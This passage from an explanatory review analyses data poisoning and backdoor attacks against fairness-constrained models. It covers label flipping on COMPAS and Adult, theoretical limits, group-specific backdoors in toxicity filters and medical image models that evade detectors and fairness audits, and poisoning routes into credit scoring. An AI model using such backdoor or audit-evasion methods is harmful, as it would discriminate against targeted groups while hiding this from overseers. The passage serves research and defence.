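| Adjusted to a gap of zero | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The last model lost 16 points of accuracy and ended with a gap of 0.53, close to what the simplified calculation predicts. Against the model held to 0.01, an attacker who could also flip labels did only slightly better than one who could only choose the records, leaving the model with a gap of 0.39 and an accuracy of 71.0%.

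The poison had little influence on the unconstrained model, which classified almost none of it correctly. The model constrained to 0.01 classified about 20% of it correctly, and nearly 40% when the researchers doubled the amount of poison, at the expense of accuracy on the clean records. In the constrained models, the larger group lost more accuracy than the smaller one, so an attacker who wants to harm a minority can't assume that a fairness constraint will help. The attacker in this experiment wanted errors of any kind, and the wider gap was a by-product.

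The comparison of gaps also favours the unconstrained model, because its attacker aimed only at accuracy, whereas the poison for the constrained models was chosen partly for its effect on fairness. When all four models received the accuracy-only poison, their gaps were 0.26, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.27, in the order of the table. These differences are modest, since the results varied by 0.07 or 0.08 from run to run, and the loosely constrained model had the smallest gap. But accuracy under the same poison still fell steadily as the constraint tightened, from 87.6% to 81.5%, then 78.0%, then 70.8%.

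The way the data were split also made the attack easier. Chang and colleagues moved the hardest 40% of COMPAS records from the clean data to the attacker's pool, as Van and colleagues later did, and this raised an ordinary model's accuracy from about 67% to 94%. For the model trained to keep its gap within 0.01, adding hard records at random raised the gap from 0.06 to 0.13, so most of the rise to 0.37 came from careful selection.

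On Adult, where the researchers set aside only the hardest 10% of records, attackers who could only select records did much less harm. For the model trained to keep its fairness gap within 0.01, the gap rose from 0.04 to at most 0.12, and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 91.7%. The attackers had far more records from the smallest group than they needed to outnumber the genuine ones, but most were probably easy to learn, so the model could fit them without doing worse on other records. Attackers who could flip labels did more harm, cutting that model's accuracy to 80.9%, about what a model would score by giving everyone the same answer.

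### Methods that look for neglected cases

Some developers try to protect small groups without recording who belongs to them. They train a model once, treat the examples it gets wrong as likely members of neglected groups, and give those examples extra weight when they train it again. Poisoned examples are often hard to learn too, so they can also get extra weight. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Just Train Twice, a widely used method of this kind, on CelebA, a collection of 162,770 face photographs. The model had to decide whether a person was blond, and blond men were the rarest group.

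The researchers added a backdoor with a poisoning rate of 1%. Just Train Twice picked out 96.7% of the blond men for extra weight, along with 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked on 97.7% of the test images that the model classified correctly without the trigger. When the researchers left the poison in the training data but gave it no extra weight, the backdoor worked on 0.3%. Accuracy for the worst-off group was 79% either way, so the usual check on this method would not have revealed the difference. The effect was weaker on Waterbirds, a smaller set of bird photographs, where the backdoor worked on 20.4% of images with the extra weight and 0.5% without it.

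Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that this confusion is hard to avoid. If an attacker flips the labels of examples from the group that the first model classifies most confidently, that model will on average give the flipped labels a lower probability than it gives the correct labels of any genuine group. If its outputs don't vary too much within groups, a rule that selects high-loss examples will select the poison ahead of the minority.

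Rules that divide influence between organisations have a similar weakness. FairFed, a federated learning method, gives more weight to participants whose fairness gap is close to the average. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fairis* that an attacker can exploit this by keeping his own gap near that average. Fair training may also make evasion easier. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), fairness interventions can leave training examples closer to the decision boundary on average, so a smaller change to an input flips the model's answer.

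### A limit for every training method

Experiments can show that particular methods fail, but a better method might still exist. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) asked what the best possible method could achieve. PAC learning is the standard mathematical framework for studying what a learner can guarantee with high probability, given enough data.

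In their model, the attacker gains control of each training record with probability α, independently of the others, so α is in effect the poisoning rate. He can't choose which records he gets, but he can replace them with anything. He knows the population, the clean data and the training method, while the learner has only the corrupted data.

Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population and P₁ the larger group's. For some sets of permitted classifiers, the following is true. For every training method there is a population and an attacker such that, with probability at least one half, the trained model's demographic parity gap exceeds that of a better available classifier by at least

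min{ α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1 }.

The theorem takes the training method as given, and the population and the attack may be tailored to it. It therefore shows that no method is safe for every population, but a method may still be safe for some.

When α is 1%, the excess gap is about 0.11 if the smaller group is 5% of the population, and about 0.024 if it is 30%. The bound reaches its maximum of 1 when α is about 8.7% for a group of 5%, and about 1.9% for a group of 1%.

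The proof describes two populations that an attacker can make indistinguishable. For example, suppose each population has 10,000 loan applicants, 500 of them from the minority, and α = 1%. Nearly all majority applicants repay and nearly all minority applicants default. There are also two rare types of applicant, red and blue, with about 50 people in each. In one population, the reds are minority members who repay and the blues are majority members who default. In the other, the reds are majority members who default and the blues are minority members who repay.

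The attacker controls about 100 records. He turns half into reds and half into blues, and gives them the groups and outcomes they would have in the other world. The data now contain about 50 reds and 50 blues of each description, whichever world is real. The learner can choose between a classifier that approves reds and refuses blues and one that does the opposite. Each is perfect in one world. The learner cannot tell which world it is in, however much data it has, so any method will choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one world. Jagielski and colleagues used the same kind of argument for a single group's accuracy.

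The right classifier approves about 10% of the minority and 99.5% of the majority. The wrong one approves none of the minority and all of the majority. The attack widens the gap from 0.89 to 1, which accounts for the 0.11, and lowers accuracy by about one point. This example establishes the limit, but it is unlike most lending because the groups were already almost completely unequal before the attack. The choice of classifiers is also artificial. If the learner could choose to approve everyone, it would have a gap of zero whatever the attacker did, though its lending decisions would be poor.

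Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that an attacker can make a model less fair without making it less accurate. In some populations, the trained model is as accurate as any classifier available, but its demographic parity gap is larger than necessary by at least min{α/(2P₀), 1}. If α is 1% and the group's share of the population, P₀, is 5%, that lower bound is 0.10. An owner who checks only accuracy would miss the attack, even with a trusted test set.

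For equal opportunity, the effect of poisoning depends on the share of the population that belongs to the smaller group and has the positive outcome. If half of a 5% minority would repay, this share is 2.5%, and the same 1% of poison can add about 0.20 to the gap.

These limits apply to every training method, including those that ignore fairness. Small groups are therefore exposed however the owner trains the model, and the limits are not evidence that a fairness constraint makes it easier to poison. The limits are also close to the most damage an attacker can do, because a learner that minimises a weighted sum of its error and its measured gap stays within a constant factor of them, given enough data.

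### What randomised decisions can save

A learner has more room for manoeuvre if it may decide some cases at random. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, studied much the same attacker but allowed classifiers that, for a chosen share of people in each group, ignore the model and toss a weighted coin. They asked how much accuracy a learner must give up to satisfy a fairness constraint on poisoned data. The answer depends on the constraint:

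| What the constraint equalises between groups | Accuracy the attacker can cost the learner, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Share approved (demographic parity) | α |
| Share approved among those who would repay (equal opportunity) | √α |
| Both error rates (equalized odds) | A constant, however small α is |
| Share who repay among those approved (predictive parity) | A constant, however small α is |

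If the constant factors were 1, poisoning 1% of the data would lower accuracy by one percentage point under demographic parity and by ten under equal opportunity. Even without a fairness constraint, an attacker who poisons a fraction α of the data can lower accuracy by an amount of order α, so by this standard demographic parity adds little to the damage.

Enforcing demographic parity on poisoned data costs little accuracy because an attacker can distort the approval rate a lot only in a small group, where correcting it affects few people. An attacker who controls a share α of the training data can shift the apparent approval rate of a group that makes up a share r of the population by at most α / ((1 − α)r + α). If the group is 5% of the population and α is 1%, the shift is at most about 17 points. The learner can cancel it by changing decisions for about 17% of the group, which is less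 than 1% of the population.

Under equal opportunity, the attacker can exploit an approval rate that is already close to 100%. Suppose the best classifier approves 95% of the creditworthy people in a small group, and the attacker makes this look like 100%. To bring the measured rate back to 95%, the learner would have to find the few records responsible, which Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack. It can instead raise the other group's rate to 100%, approving many people who will default, or give up on accuracy in the small group. If the small group's share is r, the attacker can shift its rate by roughly α/r. Matching that shift in the larger group therefore lowers accuracy by about α/r, while sacrificing the small group lowers it by at most r. The learner picks the smaller loss, so the attacker does the most damage when the two losses are equal, which happens when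 r is √α.

An attacker can use equalized odds to make a model useless. In Jagielski and colleagues' proof, one group is so small that the attacker can copy all its records with flipped labels. The group's apparent repayers and apparent defaulters then have identical features, so any classifier approves the same share of each. Equalized odds requires the model to approve equal shares of repayers and defaulters in the larger group too, so it can do no better there than if it ignored the applications. When α is 1%, a group of about 1% of the population is small enough.

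Chang and colleagues tested equalized odds, for which this theory predicts the worst results. Both of their fair-training methods already produce randomised classifiers, but randomisation didn't prevent the loss of accuracy. Their experiments don't show whether a model held to demographic parity would have lost as much. A lender might also dislike randomisation, since two identical applicants could receive different decisions and one of them would be owed an explanation.

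Konstantinov and Lampert measure both accuracy and fairness on the true population. Blum and colleagues present their own results as more optimistic, but they require the classifier to be fair only on the corrupted data and count only the accuracy it loses on the true population. A classifier can satisfy both sets of results by losing very little accuracy and looking perfectly fair on the poisoned data while being unfair to real applicants. In the example above, a group of 5% could have a true approval rate 17 percentage points away from the rate the learner measured. Blum and colleagues also describe the earlier paper as proving a constant loss of accuracy, but in its published theorem on demographic parity the guaranteed loss is at most α/(1 − α), about one percentage point when α is 1%, and the large effect is on fairness.

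### When the attacker changes only group membership

An attacker who can't change outcomes or features may still be able to change the field that records a person's group. People may also misreport their group, or the data's owner may guess it from names and addresses. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an attacker who sees all the data, chooses which records make up a share α of it, and changes only their group labels. The attacker in Konstantinov and Lampert's model can't choose which records to change.

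Standard fair training can fail badly when a classifier approves very few people in some group, because a handful of changed labels can then make a very unequal approval rate look equal. Celis and colleagues therefore also require that each group's approved members make up at least a minimum share of all the data. This excludes classifiers whose measured fairness depends on a few records. Let m be a known lower bound on that share under the best fair classifier. If every group is at least 20% of the population and the best fair classifier approves at least half of each, m can be 0.1.

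With enough data, the resulting model's error rate is within about 2α of the best fair classifier's. Its ratio of lowest to highest approval rate falls short of the target τ by at most about 8ατ/(m − 2α). For a target of 0.8 and m = 0.1, an attacker who changes one group label in a thousand can lower the ratio to 0.73 at worst. If he changes one in a hundred, the possible shortfall is 0.8, the whole target, so the ratio has no guaranteed minimum above zero, although the method may do better in practice. On COMPAS and Adult, the method had a better ratio than a model trained only for accuracy and was slightly less accurate. No rival method beat it on both ratio and accuracy.

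The method needs a minimum share for each group, and Celis and colleagues prove that any method would. Without one, and with a target of 0.8, no method can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an error rate within 50 percentage points of the best, even if the attacker changes very few labels. Random mistakes in group labels are easier to handle. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) reports on a training method built for noisy group labels. Of all the methods tested, it kept the smallest gap between groups in how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, even when 60% to 90% of the group labels were wrong. No attacker had chosen which labels to corrupt in those tests.

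### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

Fairness constraints can also correct for damaged training data. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider a disadvantaged group whose good outcomes are missing from the records or wrongly entered as bad ones. They prove that training on the biased data with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the classifier most accurate on the true population.

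Suppose the two groups are equally creditworthy, and even the best classifier is wrong about a share e of people, spread evenly. The disadvantaged group has share r of the population, and each of its repaid loans stays in the data with probability β. If β is small, defaults can outnumber repayments even among the group's best applicants, and ordinary training then refuses the whole group. Under equal opportunity, the learner can refuse all of them only if it also refuses everyone in the advantaged group, which would cause many errors. It recovers the best classifier as long as

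(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r((1 − e)β − e) > 0.

The first term is the loss from refusing good applicants from the advantaged group, and the second is the loss from refusing those from the disadvantaged group. The second term becomes negative when most of the disadvantaged group's repaid loans are missing. With r = 25%, e = 20% and nine out of ten repaid loans missing, the sum is 0.45 − 0.03 = 0.42, so the constraint works. A model trained on the same data without the constraint would refuse everyone in the disadvantaged group.

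Other fairness constraints repair less of the damage. Equalized odds still works when records are missing, but not when repayments are recorded as defaults, because the best classifier then appears to approve too many defaulters in the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity fails in both cases. For example, if half of each group is creditworthy and half of the disadvantaged group's repaid loans are missing, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity because it approves half of the advantaged group's records but only a third of the disadvantaged group's.

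*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the equal opportunity result to any distribution of data, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and stable and the bias satisfies certain conditions. The result applies only to yes-or-no decisions. As *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) points out, the recovered classifier might not produce the right probabilities, so a lender that sets interest rates by estimated risk could still charge the wrong rates.

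A fairness constraint relies on the rates measured in the small group, so it can repair the data in one case and help an attacker in another. Suppose the group includes 100 people who repaid, and the best classifier would approve 80 of them. If a careless institution loses 90 of these records at random, the classifier would approve about eight of the remaining ten, so the measured approval rate is still about 80%. An attacker who can choose which 90 records to delete would keep ten people the classifier would refuse, and the measured rate would be zero. Blum and Stangl assume that records go missing or change at random within the group, so their result offers no protection against someone who chooses which records to delete or change.

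An owner who trains with a fairness constraint therefore benefits most from checking the records in the smallest combination of group and outcome. In the COMPAS experiment, that would have meant checking at most about 360 of the 2,300 records, a figure that assumes all the poison was among them.

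## How can a backdoored model pass a fairness test and still discriminate?

Most of the attacks described so far change a model's ordinary decisions, so an owner with a trusted test set can find the damage by comparing its results across groups. This comparison misses a backdoor, because the test set contains no triggers.

A few stray triggers in the test data would hardly help. If a share q of each group's test inputs contains the trigger, and the gap runs in the same direction with and without it, then

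measured gap = (1 − q) × (gap on clean inputs) + q × (gap on triggered inputs).

Suppose a model's accuracy differs between groups by 3 points on clean inputs and by 45 points on triggered ones. If 1% of the test set contained the trigger, the measured gap would be only 3.4 points.

### Why an ordinary backdoor treats groups alike

Most backdoors are of little use to an attacker who wants to discriminate, because they work equally well on every group. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) showed this in *BadFair* with a model that flags toxic comments. They trained it on Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments, and chose comments on Jewish topics as the target group. The attacker wanted the model to classify these comments as harmless whenever they contained the trigger, so that the filter would miss abuse of Jewish people but still catch abuse of others.

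They built the attack up in steps, always with a poisoning rate of 15%. The middle columns show how often the trigger made the model answer "harmless".

| How the attacker used the trigger in training | Target group | Other comments | Accuracy gap on triggered comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to comments on any subject, all labelled harmless | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.4 points |
| Added only to the target group, all labelled harmless | 97.6% | 97.4% | 1.5 points |
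| Added to both, with false labels only in the target group | 79.5% | 24.4% | 25.6 points |
| The same, with an optimised trigger | 91.1% | 21.8% | 45.5 points |

The second row is surprising because the attacker poisoned only comments about one group, yet the trigger also worked on comments about other groups. Every triggered comment in the training data was labeled "harmless", so the model could fit them all by learning that any comment with the trigger is harmless. No training example about another group contradicted that rule.

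The attacker therefore has to add examples that contradict the simple rule. In the third row, he also puts the trigger in comments on other subjects and keeps their correct labels. The rule now mislabels toxic comments from outside the target group, so the model can fit the data only by combining the trigger with the subject of the comment. It needs no separate field for the group, because the words of the comment reveal it. The added examples also weaken the link between the trigger and the label, so the backdoor works less often on the target group. To make up for this, the attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to search for a trigger that works better on the target group and worse on everyone else.

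The accuracy gap in the last row is smaller than the difference between the two success rates. The success rates apparently count only comments that really are toxic. Accuracy also counts harmless comments, which the model still classifies correctly when the trigger pushes it towards "harmless".

Someone checking the poisoned data's labels by hand would find few errors. The attacker adds the trigger to 15% of the comments in each group but changes labels only in the target group. If that group supplied a tenth of the data, at most 1.5% of all labels would be false.

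### What the owner would see

On clean comments, the finished attack lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.4%. The accuracy gap between the groups rose from 2.7 to 3.2 points, and the equal opportunity gap rose from 7.4 to 8.2. The demographic parity gap rose more, from 14.3 to 18.5 points. An auditor might notice that increase by comparing the model with an unpoisoned version, but auditors normally have only the one model, and an 18.5-point gap would look like an ordinary flaw in a filter that was uneven to begin with. Xue and colleagues also flipped the target group's labels without a trigger, as Jagielski and colleagues had done. At the same poisoning rate, accuracy fell to 71.2% and the accuracy gap on clean comments reached 75.8 points, which any test would catch.

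The attack also worked on two other tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets and sorting news by topic, and on two other language models. Across the nine combinations of task and model, the accuracy gap on triggered inputs ranged from 43 to 79 points. With a poisoning rate of 1% on Jigsaw, the trigger worked on 82% of the target group but also on 42% of other comments. A higher poisoning rate made the backdoor selective.

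Xue and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model, but their main result on Jigsaw comes from a trigger optimised on the same type of model as the victim's. When they optimised the trigger on other types of model, the gap was 35 to 38 points instead of 45.5. When they used a sentence structure as the trigger, which their search method can't optimise, the gap was 21 points.

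### Why detectors miss it

Many backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. They take some clean examples of each class and search for a short addition that makes the model assign them all to another class. If an unusually effective addition exists, the model probably has a backdoor.

Xue and colleagues tested two such detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each kind of attack. The detectors classified between 94% and 99% of the models correctly when the backdoors were ordinary, but only 54% and 58% when they were group-specific. Guessing would give 50%. PICCOLO found 6 of the 50 models with group-specific backdoors, and DBS found 9. Both detectors searched for a trigger that works on a whole class. A group-specific trigger fails on most of the class, so it would look weak even if the search tried it.

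One remedy is to search for backdoors separately within each group. Xue and colleagues adapted PICCOLO to do this and classified 14 of 20 models correctly, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 17. The model's owner also has to know which attribute to group people by. Detectors may improve, but theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test.

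### The same attack on images

*BadFair* adapts a method that Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) developed for image classifiers in *TrojFair*. *TrojFair* also uses false labels for triggered images of the target group, correct labels for triggered images of everyone else, and a trigger optimised on a substitute model. On FairFace, a collection of face photographs, the full attack worked on 97% of women and 22% of men. Without the correctly labelled triggered images, the backdoor again worked on nearly everyone (99.6% of women and 98.9% of men).

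Two of the datasets contain photographs of skin conditions. In one, the attack targeted patients with dark skin, and the trigger was meant to make the model call their condition malignant. It did so for 92% to 94% of them, depending on the model, and for 12% to 14% of patients with lighter skin. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point. On these images, the accuracy gap between the groups shrank from 5.0 to 4.5 points in one model and grew from 4.8 to 6.7 in the other. A patient harmed by this backdoor would get a false alarm and perhaps a needless biopsy.

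In the other skin dataset, the target group was patients under 20. The unpoisoned models already had an accuracy gap of about 13 points between these patients and older ones, and the backdoored models had nearly the same gap. A fairness test would have flagged all of these models, and the owner could have corrected the gap without suspecting a backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues also adapted a detector to search group by group. They tested it on ten clean and ten backdoored models per dataset, and it classified 50% to 60% of them correctly. Its best result came on the skin-colour data, where it flagged eight of the ten backdoored models but also six of the ten clean ones.

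An earlier attack, *Un-Fair Trojan* (Furth, Khreishah and colleagues, 2022), had much weaker results. It targeted a face classifier that 20 participants trained jointly by federated learning. The trigger was a small square in the corner of the photograph, and the attacker labelled triggered photographs to match the person's gender or age group. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.23 to 0.40 for gender and from 0.51 to 0.62 for age. Accuracy fell by about a percentage point, but that is an average over 40 labels, and the attack affected only one of them.

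To produce these increases, the attacker had to replace the whole shared model with his own by sending an update large enough to cancel out all the others. Furth and colleagues acknowledge that he would need information about the other participants' models that he is unlikely to have. When he controlled 10% or 20% of the participants and sent ordinary updates, the gaps barely changed. The published results also don't include a separate gap for photographs without the trigger, so they don't show that the attacked model would pass a fairness test.

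### A backdoor that survives updates

An organisation that downloads a large model usually fine-tunes it on its own data, and again when new data arrive. Each update tends to overwrite part of what the model learned before, including any backdoor, which gives the new owner some accidental protection. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, August 2026) describes an attack designed to make a backdoor survive these updates.

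Luo and Shu attacked multimodal models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. The attacker trains a model, plants the backdoor and publishes it for others to download. In the main experiment, the images show skin lesions, the target group is women, and the trigger is meant to make the model answer "melanoma". The victim then fine-tunes the model twice, on lesions from different parts of the body. The table gives the accuracy gap between men and women on triggered images. The ranges cover three fine-tuning methods. Luo and Shu adapted the two older attacks to this setting.

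| Attack | At release | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu | 49 points | 28 to 33 | 28 to 33 |
| TrojFair | 64 points | 14 to 21 | 9 to 10 |
| BadFair | 56 points | 8 to 13 | 6 to 7 |

The older attacks control only the model's final answers. Luo and Shu also control the internal representation, the long list of numbers that a neural network computes from each input and uses to work out its answer. Inputs that the model treats as similar have similar representations. The attacker trains the model so that the trigger barely changes the representation of a man's image but greatly changes that of a woman's image. The training also gathers the women's changed representations into one tight cluster. Luo and Shu reason that an update to the model will then shift the cluster as a unit, whereas scattered representations would drift apart and the backdoor would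 stop working.

The attacker also simulates the victim's updates. He fine-tunes his own copy of the model on clean images from the same field, tests how well the trigger still works, adjusts the trigger to suit the changed model, and repeats. The trigger comes to depend on features that survive the updates. After two updates, the gap was 18 points without this simulation, 24 with it but without control of the representations, and 31 with both.

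The updates weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it. At release, the model was right about 11% of triggered images of women. After two updates, it was right about 61% to 65% of them, compared with 92% to 94% for men.

By then the model also looked fair on clean images, with a gap of less than 1.5 points and an accuracy of about 95%. At release, its accuracy on clean images was only 79%, and the gap was 8.4 points in women's favor. A hospital that tested the model at download would have had grounds for concern. However, models carrying the older attacks had similar gaps at release, and the published tables include no unpoisoned model, so the gap may come from the data rather than the backdoor.

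A more serious doubt about the design is whether the victim's updates to the model were free of poisoned data. They are supposed to use private data that the attacker can't reach, but the researchers describe poisoning 10% of the training data "at each stage". If that includes the victim's updates, each one partly renewed the backdoor, and the results overstate how well it persists.

The attack worked less well in other settings. On chest X-rays, with men as the target group, the gap on triggered images fell from 23 points at release to between 14 and 15 after two updates, and the model's accuracy on clean X-rays was only about 56% even at the end. When Luo and Shu took a trigger developed on one collection of skin images and tried it on patients from another, the gap after two updates was 5 points for one model and 9 for another, so an attacker who guesses wrongly about the victim's patients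 loses most of the effect. The three fine-tuning methods in the main experiment also freeze most of the downloaded model's parameters and train a small addition, which is common practice with large models but leaves much of the attacker's work unchanged.

Luo and Shu tried two defences. The first, spectral signatures, removes training examples with unusual internal representations. It requires the poisoned training data, which somebody who downloads a finished model doesn't have. Even with this defence, the gap on triggered images grew from 8 to 16 points over the three stages. The second, fine-pruning, removes parts of the network that clean inputs hardly use. Removing 30% cut the gap after two updates from 14.6 points to 5.7. That is a substantial reduction, but the starting gap was only about half the one in the main results, so the test is little evidence of how well fine-pruning works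 against the stronger version of the backdoor. Luo and Shu write that a typical fairness audit would flag the remaining 5.7-point gap, but an audit would measure that gap only if its test images contained the trigger.

They also report that the backdoor grows stronger if the victim mixes old training data into each update, a common way to stop a model forgetting. This is plausible, since retraining on old data would preserve the backdoor along with everything else, but the numbers behind it are unreliable. That comparison gives a gap of 58 to 69 points under the three ordinary fine-tuning methods, while the main table gives 28 to 33 for the same model, data and methods.

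### Who would add the trigger?

These attacks harm no one until someone puts the trigger into the victim's input. Loan applicants and patients who send a doctor a photograph of a mole have no reason to add a trigger that will hurt them, so how realistic a group-specific backdoor is depends largely on who else handles the input.

In the toxic-comment attack, the person who writes an abusive comment can put the trigger in it, and has a reason to, because they want the comment to get past the model. The harm falls on the people the comment is about, who have no control over its wording. An attacker could also share the trigger with others for use in their own comments. The same could happen wherever one person writes the input and another bears the consequences, as with references, complaints or reports to the police.

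In medicine, the attacker needs someone to add the trigger to the patient's image before it reaches the model. Zheng and colleagues suggest profit or a wish to cause chaos as motives, but do not explain who would mark the photograph. Luo and Shu's trigger is even harder to deliver, because it slightly changes pixels all over the image and adds text to the question. Replacing it with a square patch reduced the gap after two updates from 31 points to 9, and replacing it with a border around the image reduced the gap to 11. A sticker on the skin would therefore be a poor substitute, and the attacker would need to control the software that prepares images for the model.

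An attacker with that much control could often falsify the answers directly, but a group-specific backdoor would still offer two advantages. The attacker could add the same trigger to every image without knowing who the patients are, because the model would separate them by group. This step would look like neutral image processing to anyone reading the code. The attacker could also switch the trigger off during an audit. A supplier that provides both the model and the surrounding software is in the best position to do this, and an auditor who tests the model outside that software would find nothing wrong.

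An attacker who chooses a naturally occurring trigger does not need to deliver it. *FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical social media company that plants a spy in a rival's moderation team. The spy poisons the training data so that the rival's filter wrongly flags harmless posts connected with a minority. Some of the paper's triggers are ordinary words that people would use without prompting. In tabular data such as health records, the trigger could be a combination of values that some real patients already have.

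A natural trigger is easier to find because it also appears in clean test data. By the formula above, a word that appears in 1% of posts would barely change the overall gap, but an auditor who compared groups separately among posts containing that word would see the full effect. The attacker has to choose between a rare trigger, which he must add to inputs himself, and a common one, whose effect can be detected in the test set.

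### Discrimination without a planted backdoor

An attacker may not need access to a model's training. In *Everyone's a little bit racist* (October 2026), Cerreta and Costa searched for a way to make an already trained image filter sort faces by ethnicity. The filter, from the company Falcons.ai, classifies images as normal or unsafe (sexual or violent). They could only submit images and read the resulting scores.

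Their program generates overlays that brighten, recolour or distort parts of a picture. It applies each overlay to several hundred faces, keeps the overlays that best push one group towards "unsafe" and the other towards "normal", then varies them and repeats the process. The search took about five hours on a single computer. In three runs, the best overlays made the filter label white faces unsafe and Black faces normal with 73%, 84% and 86% accuracy on new photographs. Accuracy was only 64% to 66% for separating men from women or younger people from older ones, where guessing would give 50%.

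Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, but it is closer to evasion. The attacker leaves the filter unchanged and adds one fixed overlay that works on many images. The filter would therefore perform the same on a fairness test as before, and a search for tampering would find none. Their attacker mainly wants to use somebody else's model as a free ethnicity classifier, but an intermediary who added the overlay to every photograph could make the filter block one group's pictures.

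They attribute the result to bias already present in the filter, and report that white faces became the unsafe group in all twelve runs on ethnicity. But their published scoring formula assigns each group to an answer before the search begins, which could by itself explain why every run went the same way. The bias explanation is also uncertain, because the method made a classifier of handwritten digits, which has no demographic bias to exploit, tell the letter A from the letter B with 96% accuracy. An overlay may instead amplify whatever visible difference the model responds to, and skin tone is easier for it to use than age or gender.

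The search is easy to notice because finding one overlay can take up to 26 million queries. Cerreta and Costa think that limiting queries per account, or monitoring for long runs of similar images, would make the search much harder, but they tested neither. Once an attacker has the overlay, image processing does little to stop it. Lightly blurring, compressing, brightening or shifting the pictures lowered its accuracy by about two points at most.

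## How could a credit scoring model be poisoned?

A lender assembles its training data from several sources over months or years. The applicant fills in a form. A credit bureau, which collects payment records from many lenders, supplies a file on the applicant's past debts. Other vendors sell identity checks, income estimates or ready-made scores. If the lender approves the loan, its own systems later record whether the borrower repaid, and that record becomes the label when the lender next retrains the model.

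### Who can reach the data

| Step | Who could alter the data | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Applicants, brokers, fraud rings | The record gets a repayment label only if the lender approves the loan |
| Bureau file | A lender that reports payments, bureau staff, identity thieves | Borrowers can dispute entries, and other lenders' reports may contradict them |
| Vendors' data | The vendor's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems | The lender can compare vendors, but rarely sees how they produce their figures |
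| Repayment label | Staff who record payments, debt collectors, whoever defines "default" | Bank records show what the borrower actually paid |
| Retraining | Data teams and contractors who select and clean the records | Access logs and earlier copies of the data |

An ordinary applicant has little reason to poison a credit scoring model, since lying on one form is easier. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, study this simpler manipulation on loans from Lending Club, a platform where individuals fund other people's loans. They let the attacker change only the fields an applicant could alter.

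A fraud ring can influence a lender's next credit model by submitting many applications. FINOS, a finance industry body for open-source software, warns that fraudsters can feed misleading information to credit models that keep learning from new data. A ring might repay small loans until the model rates a certain kind of borrower as low risk, then borrow larger sums and disappear. The ring profits from this, whereas most attackers have to spend money to poison a model. It could also harm a group unintentionally. If its members borrow under false identities with addresses in one district and never repay, the next model may rate people in that district as likely to default.

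Insiders don't need to take out loans, and they can change thousands of labels at once. Most published attacks assume something close to an insider's access. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a study of insurance models, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) point out that in practice a company should guard its stored training data well. They think an attacker would find it easier to insert records when the company retrains a model or takes in data from outside.

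### Refused applicants leave no evidence

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its own decisions determine which applicants get a label in the training data. This is known as the *selective labels* problem. If a model wrongly favours a group, the mistake tends to correct itself, because the borrowers default and their defaults enter the next training file. A mistake against a group can persist, because people who never received a loan have no repayment records to correct it. An attacker who wants loans for bad borrowers therefore has to keep poisoning the data, while one who wants a group refused may need to do so only once.

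Suppose a lender makes 6,000 loans a year and retrains its model annually on the last two years of loans, or 12,000 records. Each year 400 of the loans go to people from one mainly minority district, and 90% of them repay. For simplicity, assume that every loan ends within a year and that the model approves applicants from the district if at least 80% of the district's recorded loans were repaid. Before one retraining, an insider changes 100 of the district's 720 repayments to defaults, 50 from each year, for a poisoning rate of 0.8%.

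| | District's loans in the training file | Recorded as repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attack | 800 | 720 (90%) | Approve |
| First retraining, after the attack | 800 | 620 (77.5%) | Refuse |
| Second retraining, no further attack | 400 | 310 (77.5%) | Refuse |
| Second retraining, if the lender knew how refused applicants would have behaved | 800 | 670 (84%) | Approve |

Of the 400 people refused after the first retraining, 360 would have repaid. Their records would have diluted the poisoned data enough to reverse the decision. Without them, the model's only evidence about the district is the one remaining poisoned year. By the third retraining, the file contains no loans to the district, and the model can only extrapolate from other borrowers.

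The lender's default rate would improve slightly once it stopped lending in the district, from 5.3% to 5.0% if 95% of its other borrowers repay. The lender can't calculate the district's true positive rate, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid, but it can still see that the district's approval rate has fallen.

Lending to a random tenth of the refused applicants would slowly break the loop. It would add 40 loans a year, and 36 of those borrowers would repay. After the second retraining, the model would still refuse the district, because the data would show 346 repayments out of 440 loans (79%). The third retraining would use only the 80 random loans, 90% of which were repaid, so the model would approve the district. The lender would bear the losses from about four defaults a year.

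This loop follows from arithmetic, but there is little experimental evidence of how it behaves in a real lender's system. The experiments on credit data described below don't follow a lender through successive rounds of lending and retraining. The usual research data couldn't show the loop anyway, because it leaves out people who were refused a loan. For example, the Lending Club collection used in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) contains only issued loans, about 396,000 of them from 2007 to 2016, each marked as repaid or written off. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who survey attacks on financial AI in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, describe manipulated retraining as a way to shift a credit model's decisions gradually, and note that private datasets and systems make results in this field hard to reproduce.

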